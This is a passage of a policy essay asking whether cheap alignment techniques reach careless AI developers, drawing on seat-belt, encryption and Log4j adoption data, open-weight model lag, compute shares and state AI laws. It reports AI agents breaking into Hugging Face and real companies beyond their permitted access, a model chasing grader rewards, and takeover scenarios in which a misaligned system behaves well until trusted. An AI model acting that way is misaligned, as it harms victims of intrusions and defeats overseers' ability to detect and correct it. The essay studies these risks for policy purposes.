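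Probably few of these downloads happen because someone decided to stay vulnerable. A program's settings may specify an old version of Log4j, or the program may include another component that requires one, and the build software downloads it without anyone looking. Fixing this also takes work, because somebody has to find every copy of Log4j, replace it and check that the program still runs. A company that gives the matter no thought keeps its old settings and stays exposed.

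### What price, defaults and enforcement each did

| Precaution | Price to the user | Effort | Who bears most of the harm | Default | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | About $178 a year from large sellers in 2015, then free | Set up once, with automatic renewal | Visitors to the site | At some hosting companies | 30–45% of Chrome page loads in 2015, 95–99% around 2020 |
| Hand washing | Free to staff where the hospital has supplies | Many times a shift | Mostly patients | No | Median of 40% in older studies, average of 59.6% in intensive care up to 2018 |
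| Seat belts | Included in the car | A few seconds each trip | The person not wearing one | No, but the law requires use in every state except New Hampshire | 14% in 1983, 91% in 2024 |
| Log4j repair | Free | Finding, replacing and testing every copy | The company running the software and its customers | No, where settings name an old version | 87% of downloads in 2025 |

A low price alone did not get most people to use these precautions. Six out of seven drivers did not wear the seat belt already in their car. More than a year and a half after certificates became free, three-quarters of the less popular websites hosted on their operators' own servers had no encryption. Sceptics of Karnofsky's strategy can fairly cite these figures.

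But most of the people who ignored a free precaution later adopted it. If the 86 percent of drivers who didn't wear seat belts in 1983 had been firmly opposed to them, an ordinary traffic fine would not have brought the figure down to 9 percent. Most had presumably never formed the habit. A survey in 1983 would have made them look insensitive to cost, since they weren't using something free, but it would have been a poor guide to how they would respond to a law. Similarly, an AI developer's failure to use a cheap safeguard today is weak evidence of how that developer would respond to a law requiring it.

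Low prices also increased adoption indirectly by making it easier to put pressure on those who hadn't adopted the precaution, though this worked only because someone applied the pressure. Google could hardly have shamed small websites for lacking a certificate that cost $178 a year, and a state can't sensibly fine drivers for not wearing belts their cars don't have. Thompson and colleagues say that the spread of encryption allowed Chrome to consider stricter measures against the sites that remained unencrypted.

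Defaults work best when one decision covers many uses. A hosting company can encrypt a million sites at once, but nurses have to wash their own hands each time. Alignment techniques differ in the same way. Filtering the training data once protects every copy of a model, but someone has to keep reading an agent's reasoning for signs of deception, even when they are busy.

### Limits of the comparison

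These four precautions are well known and well measured, and all of them work. Developers can be much less sure that an alignment technique works, so they have a better excuse for leaving it out. The uptake figures also count different things (page loads for Chrome, downloads for Sonatype, and occasions in the hospital studies), so 87 percent in one row of the table isn't necessarily better than 60 percent in another.

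Drivers and nurses act as individuals, often out of habit, while the most advanced AI models come from a small number of companies with lawyers and safety staff. A regulator or journalist can watch 20 companies much more closely than police can watch millions of drivers. But a large AI company can lobby against a rule or move work to another country, whereas a few drivers who enjoy breaking the law can't do much to stop it from working for everyone else.

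The most important difference between these fields and AI is how much harm the holdouts can do. When a driver doesn't wear a seat belt, the main victim is usually the driver, and everyone else's belts still work. Ninety percent uptake therefore counts as a success, because it prevents most of the deaths that belts can prevent. Encryption is a little closer to what worries people about AI. Thompson and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one unencrypted page load to attack a user, however many other sites have switched. The harm is still usually limited to that user.

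In the earlier example of 20 AI developers, 90 percent uptake would still leave two holdouts. The total risk of a catastrophe would be about 10 percent if each holdout posed a 5 percent risk, and 75 percent if each posed a 50 percent risk.

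## Whether a few careless developers could decide the outcome

Whether a few holdouts could cause a catastrophe depends mainly on whether any of them has the money, computing power and skill to build a system that could cause one, and whether everyone else would be unable to stop that system in time.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Nobody tracks how far careless developers are behind the leaders, because nobody has a list of them. The lag of open-weight models is a useful substitute, because a developer who can't build an advanced model can download one and retrain it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from an open-weight model's release to the first day a public closed model had reached the same score on an index of many tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes a similar comparison with its own index. Britain's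 AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag in hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The most capable since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
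| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release |

The gap in hacking ability between closed and open-weight models was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, then narrowed in early 2026. AISI warned that the narrowing might not continue, because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April that open-weight models had yet to match. Barry's later figure is at the long end of AISI's range, which fits that warning, although Barry and AISI used different tests.

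All these figures compare public models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer. Secret models held by the trailing developers would make it shorter. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, thinks it quite possible that Chinese developers have some very good secret models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

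Hobbyists are further behind because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Followers stay this close partly by learning from the leaders. They can train on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation, or copy methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow so closely.

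The leaders therefore have some control over the lag. Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Its countermeasures have so far cut that number by 90 to 99 percent and may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (2026). Anthropic doubts this will last. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggests that such measures, together with tighter rules on renting chips, could lengthen the lag to nine months.

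Careful developers can use a lead to prepare defences or to slow down. Dario Amodei, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. ChinaTalk is more hopeful about delaying the release of finished models. If American companies held each one back for another six months, their followers would have to wait six more months to copy it, so the gap might hardly shrink.

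### Who has the computing power

Computing power is much more concentrated than these short lags suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The United States has acquired 72 percent of the total since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Epoch AI figures reported in Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips, but it relies more on weaker ones.

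Those percentages imply that the United States has about seven times as much as China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a ratio of roughly 16 but finds American models only about six and a half months ahead, so a large advantage in chips seems to produce only a short lead.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a formula that helps explain this. They combine many tests into a single score for a model's ability, C, and relate it to the number of arithmetic operations used in training, F:

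C = k ln F + b

Here b measures the quality of the algorithms and k measures how much extra computation helps. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of computation adds the same amount of ability, however much a developer already uses. Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.168 and find that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. With equally good algorithms, seven times the computation would add about 0.33 units, or seven months of progress. Sixteen times the computation would add ten months. The match with the observed lag is partly luck, since a country's chips don't all go into one model, and some have to serve customers.

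### Why falling costs widen the circle

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. Ho and colleagues find that b, the measure of algorithmic quality, rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation F needed to reach a given ability C therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. Training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $167 million a year from now and $28 million in two years.

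Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before. If that continued, the $28 million would fall to about $16 million.

The sixfold figure is only a central estimate. Ho and colleagues based k on three families of Meta's Llama models, and their results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an earlier estimate of threefold. The table shows how much the difference between estimates matters for training that costs $1 billion today, assuming hardware prices stay the same.

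| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Threefold | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| Sixfold | $167 million | $28 million | $4.6 million |
| Fiftyfold | $20 million | $400,000 | $8,000 |

The last row is hard to believe, and even the sixfold row understates the cost, because it counts only the computation for the final training run and not staff, data or failed experiments. A small developer also benefits only from methods that it can discover, copy or read about. Still, many universities and medium-sized companies could raise $28 million, while very few organisations can spend $1 billion on one model.

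The leading developers use the better algorithms too, and they keep adding chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the frontier kept advancing by 0.55 units a year, it would have moved 1.1 units, about twice the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, by the time a developer with $28 million reached today's level.

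Whether the leading developers' progress offers any protection from careless ones depends on the kind of danger. If a catastrophe requires a fixed level of ability, such as enough biological knowledge to guide someone through making a pathogen, falling costs will eventually put that ability within reach of careless developers, even if others have better models. But if a catastrophe requires outwitting the best defenders of the day, a developer two years behind may never succeed.

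### The 90 percent argument

Karnofsky expects careful developers to be able to win even if others stay careless. According to the summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, this is because the side with "90% of resources" has usually won in the past. If several companies had well-aligned systems, those systems could watch for dangerous ones and counter them. On this view, a cheap technique doesn't need to reach every developer, only those who together have most of the resources. Four holdouts out of 20 developers might be negligible if they had 2 percent of the computing power between them, but a serious threat with half.

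He also thinks careful developers could do a great deal with a short lead. Once AI systems work at about a human level, a few months might yield millions of person-years of research on alignment and defence. Getting one million person-years in three months would require systems that do the work of four million people. Even the 64-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro would be very valuable to a company that could run such systems and spent the time on safety.

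Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power developers use allow a rough check of Karnofsky's 90 percent figure. In December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. If SpaceXAI, with 10 percent of the total, were the only careless developer of the five, the other four would have had about 90 percent. If Meta were careless too, the remaining three would have had about 74 percent.

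But most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. Much of that other computing power belongs to companies whose precautions nobody has graded. Some of them only run other people's models and might or might not help in an emergency. The shares have changed since the estimate, because SpaceX has begun renting capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google.

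The historical pattern also has exceptions, since countries with far greater resources than their opponents have lost wars. Those countries usually survived to fight again, but a defeat by a powerful AI system might be final, so winning most confrontations may not be enough. If careful developers had a 95 percent chance of winning each of ten independent confrontations, their chance of winning all ten would be only about 60 percent.

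Karnofsky himself describes how a misaligned system could get around the defenders. Its best strategy might be to behave well, stay helpful and wait while people give it more and more control. The careful companies' systems would then have no bad behaviour to detect. He gives humanity only about even odds if it stays as reckless as it is now, and he doesn't think the risk can become low without government policy.

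### Why attack may be easier than defence

Critics of this view argue that an attacker doesn't need to match the defenders' total resources, because the attacker chooses where to strike. Suppose defenders spread 90 units of resources evenly over nine fields, such as computer security, disease control and the power grid. Each field then gets 10 units, so an attacker with only 10 units can match the defenders by concentrating on one field. If there are 18 fields to protect, each gets only 5 units, and the same attacker has twice as many as the defenders in whichever field it chooses.

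This is less of a problem with computing power than with soldiers, because defenders can move computing power to the threatened field within minutes if they notice the attack. They can also use overlapping defences. If an attack must pass five independent defences that each miss 20 percent of attacks, only about one in 3,000 will get through. But if the attacker finds a route with only one such defence, one attack in five will get through. Strong defences everywhere else won't help if success in that one field is enough to take over or cause a catastrophe.

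The law also restricts defenders more than attackers. A misaligned system can steal money and break into data centres to get more computing power. A company with an aligned system must respect other companies' property and may have no right to interfere with a rival's system before that system commits a crime. The rival could consent, but a careless developer is unlikely to agree that its own product is a threat.

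#### The argument from proliferation

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Seth Herd, 2024) is gloomier. Herd assumes that researchers solve alignment and that the first AI systems with general human-level abilities follow their owners' orders. Unless someone stops further projects, more and more people will control systems that can improve themselves. Any of them could order a system to hide, build robot factories in secret and keep improving until it could defeat everyone else. Herd compares this to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

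A commenter objected that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning group with an early lead could use the same advantage to prevent dangerous projects. Herd agreed but said that decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, while ruthless people would not. After the discussion, he thought the first groups probably would try to stop the others, even at some risk. He also thought the world could survive a handful of such systems controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely.

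Herd's attackers are malicious. A careless developer wouldn't order a takeover, but might build a misaligned system that attempted one on its own. That system would have the same reasons as Herd's attackers to hide and strike early. But it would probably have less help, since its developer would want it to do its normal work and might notice missing money or computing power. Perfecting alignment elsewhere would protect people from this system only if aligned systems were good at stopping it.

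#### Hacking, biology and hidden factories

The best evidence comes from hacking. Defenders with access to the leading models can look for flaws first, and AISI describes the lag as time for them to prepare. But fixing a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. A model six or seven months behind the frontier could therefore exploit the defenders' fixes. Many organisations are slower to install fixes than browser users, as the continuing downloads of flawed Log4j versions show.

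Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long attack on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These results don't show that a lagging model could defeat a strong defence, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

Attackers probably have their greatest advantage in biology. A pathogen can spread by itself, while defenders have to identify it, develop a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to people. AI may speed up vaccine design, but trials and manufacturing will still take time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A model that reaches a certain level of ability is dangerous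 in this way even if the leading models are far ahead of it, so the leaders' progress is least reassuring in biology.

Herd's argument relies mostly on hidden manufacturing and self-improvement, for which there is little direct evidence. The concentration of computing power currently weakens his argument. A system trying to improve itself in secret would need many advanced chips, most of which are in large data centres whose owners would notice a big unpaid job. This protection would gradually shrink if training became cheaper.

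Karnofsky's case depends less on any one of these fields than on detection and on using AI labour to improve alignment before systems become much more capable than people. In his interview, he lists cyberattacks and persuasion among the overrated AI risks, so he could concede that attackers have an advantage in hacking and still expect defenders to prevent a takeover. It would be harder for him to concede the same about biology, where an attacker might need to succeed only once.

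### When the careless developer is a leader

The discussion so far has been about a careless developer that is behind its competitors. If the careless developer is a leader, others lose the protection of that lag, because nobody else has a better system to contain the dangerous one.

This case is plausible. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the model was close to the frontier. Ho and colleagues give it the same ability score as OpenAI's o3, released less than three months earlier. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored only 0.14 units higher, or about three months of progress. SpaceXAI was still probably fifth in computing power at the end of 2025, with far more than any small developer could afford.

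Leading developers with better reputations also make serious mistakes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own tests. It found three occasions on which Claude had hacked into a real company, the first in April 2026 (Cain 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did. Two of the companies learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them. Anthropic looked for these failures and reported them, which a careless developer might not have done, but its precautions had still failed for months without anyone noticing.

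Doubts about OpenAI's models continued after the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), calls the replacement "pretty misaligned", partly because it seems to pursue what an automated grader would reward rather than what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, and the faults are obvious enough for customers to complain about, which makes them less dangerous than a hidden fault in a leading model would be.

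A careless leader would still have strong competitors. In late 2025 the ten best models in Ho and colleagues' ranking were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. If leads stay that short, several careful companies could combine against a careless one and have considerably more computing power than it does. But if AI systems take over most AI research, a small lead might grow quickly. A careless developer could then use the few months that Karnofsky hopes careful developers will spend on safety to get too far ahead for anyone to contain.

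### Measurements that would help settle the matter

Existing measurements of lag mostly show how good a model a customer can get without paying a closed developer. To judge the objection, researchers would need to measure the abilities that could cause a catastrophe, include private models, and sort developers by their precautions instead of by country or by whether they publish weights. They would also need to test defence directly, for example by having one company secretly plant misaligned agents in a simulated economy and counting how many another company's systems catch.

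| Measurement | Result that would support Karnofsky | Result that would support his critics |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in dangerous abilities between careful and careless developers, including private models | Long and stable | Short, shrinking, or reversed because a careless developer leads |
| Share of computing power used by developers with verified precautions | About 90 percent or more | Well below that, or falling |
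| Cost of training a model to a fixed dangerous level | Falls slowly | Falls sixfold a year or faster |
| Time to install a security fix, compared with the time to turn it into an attack | Most users install the fix first | Attackers usually have a working method first |
| Time from detecting a new pathogen to distributing a vaccine or treatment | Short enough to stop an outbreak early | Much longer than the pathogen takes to spread |
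| Share of planted misaligned agents that other developers' systems catch | High, with few false alarms, even when the agents are patient | Low for agents that behave well until late |

The last test would be the hardest to trust, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. The researchers would also plant faults they knew how to create, while a careless developer might produce one nobody had thought to look for.

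## Whether rules and suppliers can reach developers who do not volunteer

A developer who would never choose a cheap alignment technique may still use it if the law requires it. Some people therefore value low costs because they think governments will find a cheap technique easier to require. Unlike Karnofsky, they don't expect careless companies to copy careful ones.

Companies have less reason to fight a cheap mandate, and they can't plausibly say it will ruin small competitors. A cheap mandate is also easier to enforce. Suppose a company sees no value in a technique and faces a $1 million fine for leaving it out. It would save money by paying the fine if the technique costs $20 million, but by complying if the technique costs $300,000 and it expects the state to catch it more than 30 percent of the time.

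Dario Amodei now doubts that example alone is enough. In a November 2026 essay, he argued that only a law could secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But he also said that he asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

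Critics answer that developers who refuse a free technique are also the hardest to regulate. A hobbyist may work under a pseudonym. A foreign company may have no staff or assets in the country that passes the law. A rich company can lobby against the law or treat the fine as an expense. A mandate might therefore bind mostly companies that would have used the technique anyway. The American AI laws exempt nearly every developer, so they lack the near-universal coverage that was part of why seat belt laws worked.

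### How the American laws passed

California's experience suggests that less demanding laws are easier to pass. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, because of objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. The law firm Steptoe notes that SB 53 left out earlier proposals' requirements for outside audits and for a "kill switch" in some AI systems. Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

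New York made similar concessions. Its RAISE Act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but legislators cut both limits by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

But legislators made these laws cheaper to obey by removing duties, not by waiting for research to make the duties cheaper to meet. This history therefore doesn't show that a law requiring a filter with 1 percent overhead would win votes that one requiring a filter with 24 percent overhead would lose. The lower fines also weaken the argument about enforcement, because a small fine is enough to make a developer comply only if complying costs even less.

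Legislators have since become more demanding. According to the California State Assembly, a committee version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law left that requirement out, but Illinois passed one in 2026 that starts in 2028. OpenAI, which had raised concerns about SB 53 before it passed, has asked California to strengthen it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other companies' security. OpenAI's own agents had just attacked Hugging Face, so embarrassment probably did more to change its position than any fall in costs.

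State laws could also disappear. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Who has to comply

All three state laws apply to "frontier models", which SB 53 defines by a training threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, about 3,000 times what O'Brien and colleagues used for their model in *Deep Ignorance*. The table draws on the text of SB 53 in the legal database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amended RAISE Act from the New York State Senate (2026). For Illinois it relies on Latham & Watkins and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which says that SB 315 closely follows the other states' definitions and thresholds. The last row covers the European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

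| Law | Models covered | Who has the full duties | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, a risk summary with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state | $1 million, then $3 million |
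| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Closely follows California and New York | As in California | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | General-purpose models | Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation for most models; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for those with systemic risk | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

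The state laws cover misalignment as well as misuse. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve a model helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

California's SB 53 requires any developer that trains a frontier model to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but the fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded startup such as LeCun's AMI Labs could therefore train an enormous model with investors' money and face no fine under SB 53 until its revenue passed that threshold.

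The Grok 4 launch shows how much difference a law like California's SB 53 might make to a careless leader. xAI released the model in July 2025 without a safety report. If SB 53 had been in force then, and both xAI and Grok 4 had met its thresholds, this would have been a violation. The maximum fine would have been $1 million, or 0.01 percent of the $10 billion that xAI had just raised. The company might have worried more about being sued by the state's attorney general than about the fine.

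#### Open weights and fine-tuning

Neither California nor New York exempts open-weight models. Both define deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, which covers publishing its weights. New York exempts academic research at its own accredited universities.

The European Union exempts free and open-source models from some of its documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk. Developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, so for these models the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act focuses on precautions before release and on warning later users, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The paper notes that Mistral had reportedly committed to the code. A year later, Mistral still had no published safety framework, so signing didn't lead it to explain its precautions to the public.

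These rules mostly don't cover people who modify existing models. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to a model's total computation, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals in ten minutes uses a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the original computation.

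#### Plans instead of techniques

None of these laws requires a particular alignment technique. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the usual approach as requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. The EU comes closest to prescribing a method, because it requires makers of models with systemic risk to attack their own models to find weaknesses. A company could obey all four laws without filtering its pretraining data or running anything like Anthropic's classifiers.

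California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a reluctant company has a reason to keep its framework vague and unambitious. Illinois's auditors will check compliance, but they can't fail a company for omitting a technique that neither the law nor the company's framework mentions. Critics can still attack a published framework, though, and California and New York forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

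Legislators have good reason not to require a specific technique, because researchers might later find that it fails, as data filtering apparently did in gpt-oss, and the law would still require it. A more flexible rule could make each large developer state whether it uses certain cheap techniques and, if not, why. Each developer would have to write little more than a paragraph, and the statements would help outsiders distinguish developers that had tried and rejected a technique from those that had never considered it.

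### Models below the threshold

Legislators chose computation as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December 2026, cast doubt on that guide. According to the account of the essay in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

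*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's figure already includes the later stages of training, so counting them doesn't bring most of its models above SB 53's threshold. A commenter there adds that Anthropic said "most" of its models fall below the threshold, so its largest, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed it. SB 53 may therefore cover Anthropic's most powerful models but not most of its releases.

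The gap matters mainly for companies that publish only the safety reports the law requires. A careless developer that trained as efficiently as Anthropic could release a model close to the frontier without California law requiring a report on it.

The Hugging Face attack has already exposed a gap of this kind in SB 53, which did not cover it. Wiener called this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish blames reliance on the computing threshold, ITHome reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. But a lower threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the attack did neither.

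Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, the EU's current threshold. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress, or about 25 months at the older estimate of threefold a year.

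California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only legislators can adopt them. It must consider whether a developer can know before training that a definition applies, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can predict fairly well whether a definition based on computation will apply. Scores on ability tests would identify dangerous models more directly, but they aren't available until the model exists, and a careless developer may never run the tests. Legislators could use computation to decide which developers must run the tests, and the results to decide what else those developers must do.

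### What China's binding rules cover

China regulates AI extensively, but its binding rules mainly cover how applications affect their users. Özcan and colleagues explain that China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models and focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers misalignment, including the risk that models may acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and get around safety controls. But according to SemiAnalysis, which found few published safety results from Chinese developers, the framework creates no mandatory duties that depend on how capable a model is. SemiAnalysis also concluded, The Indian Express reports, that China doesn't require frontier developers to assess those risks or publish the results. A company can therefore obey the binding rules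 on content and still publish the weights of a model that it never tested for hacking or resisting shutdown.

This is a choice about what to regulate. Beijing could probably reach Chinese companies with a new rule, since Asia Society found that they treat safety mainly as compliance. American states have much less influence over them. New York's law covers any frontier model that operates in the state, and Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, but a state official would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with few American assets.

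### Suppliers

Developers that no regulator can reach still rely on other people's websites, computers, chips and software. A supplier could build a precaution into its product, as web hosts did with encryption, so that even customers who never think about safety would use it. None of the four laws above makes these suppliers responsible for their customers' safety work.

#### Model hosts

A host such as Hugging Face can see every file that users upload publicly and can test a model without the uploader's help. It could display the results beside the download button, so a careless developer's model would come with a safety report even if the developer didn't write one. It can also restrict who downloads a model or remove it, but in practice it tolerates thousands of altered models.

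A determined developer can upload a banned model elsewhere or give it a harmless name, so a ban would mostly make altered models harder to find. That would still discourage people who only mildly dislike refusals. Hosts also cannot see what companies such as Abliteration do, because it sells access to an altered model without publishing the weights.

Developers sometimes attach licence terms to their models that forbid dangerous uses, but these terms do little unless someone enforces them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, even though Meta's licence prohibited this.

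#### Cloud companies

A cloud company knows who pays for its computers, how many chips they rent and for how long, but it often can't see what they are training. It could still refuse very large jobs to customers with no safety framework, and it could easily identify those jobs by the number of chips they need. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 of them.

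Better algorithms would make such jobs harder to notice. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, about 900 of the same chips could produce an equally capable model two years later, and a cloud company might treat that as an ordinary order. The customer could also split the work among several companies or rent chips in another country. Cloud companies have even less influence over a hobbyist with a laptop, or over SpaceXAI, which owns so many chips that it rents some to others.

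#### Chip sellers

Chip sellers know their direct customers and can refuse a sale, but they have little control over a chip after it ships. Governments already restrict sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that in July 2026 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers with a 25 percent surcharge, but blocked exports of the newer Blackwell chips to mainland China. A US trade official called the quantity shipped trivial.

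These controls restrict buyers by country, however careful they are, so a reckless American company can buy as many chips as it can afford. Governments could instead make large sales depend on safety practices, but buyers could get around that rule in the same ways Chinese companies get around the controls now, including smuggling and distillation.

#### Authors of training software

Many small developers fine-tune models with free software such as Unsloth. Its maintainers usually can't see what people train on their own computers, and can't stop them because anyone can edit open-source code. But the maintainers choose the default settings, and developers who give the matter no thought are the most likely to keep them.

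Safety defaults in training software could prevent some damage. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards through small, seemingly harmless changes that standard tests often missed. By default, training software could mix some safety examples into each run and compare the model's refusals and honesty before and after. This would take little extra computing, although some users would switch it off if it slowed them down or made their models refuse more.

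Software can just as easily spread unsafe practices, as Weidmann's tool for removing refusals did. Safer defaults in other tools won't stop anyone who chooses to use it.

### The open-weights letter

Many of these suppliers have publicly opposed restrictions on open models. On 24 July 2026, they and other companies released a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It initially had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land, and a later version lists about 270. The signatories include Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, AMD and Unsloth, as well as OpenAI, SpaceX, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz.

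The letter followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models. They also argue that closed models can fail without outsiders noticing and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" instead.

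Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when the first harm is likely to be small, but not when a model could help someone start a pandemic. Many signatories also profit from open models by selling the chips or renting out the computers that run them, so they seem unlikely to turn customers away voluntarily. But hosts could test the models they list, and software authors could add safety checks, without contradicting the letter. Such measures would fit the signatories' argument that openness makes models safer.

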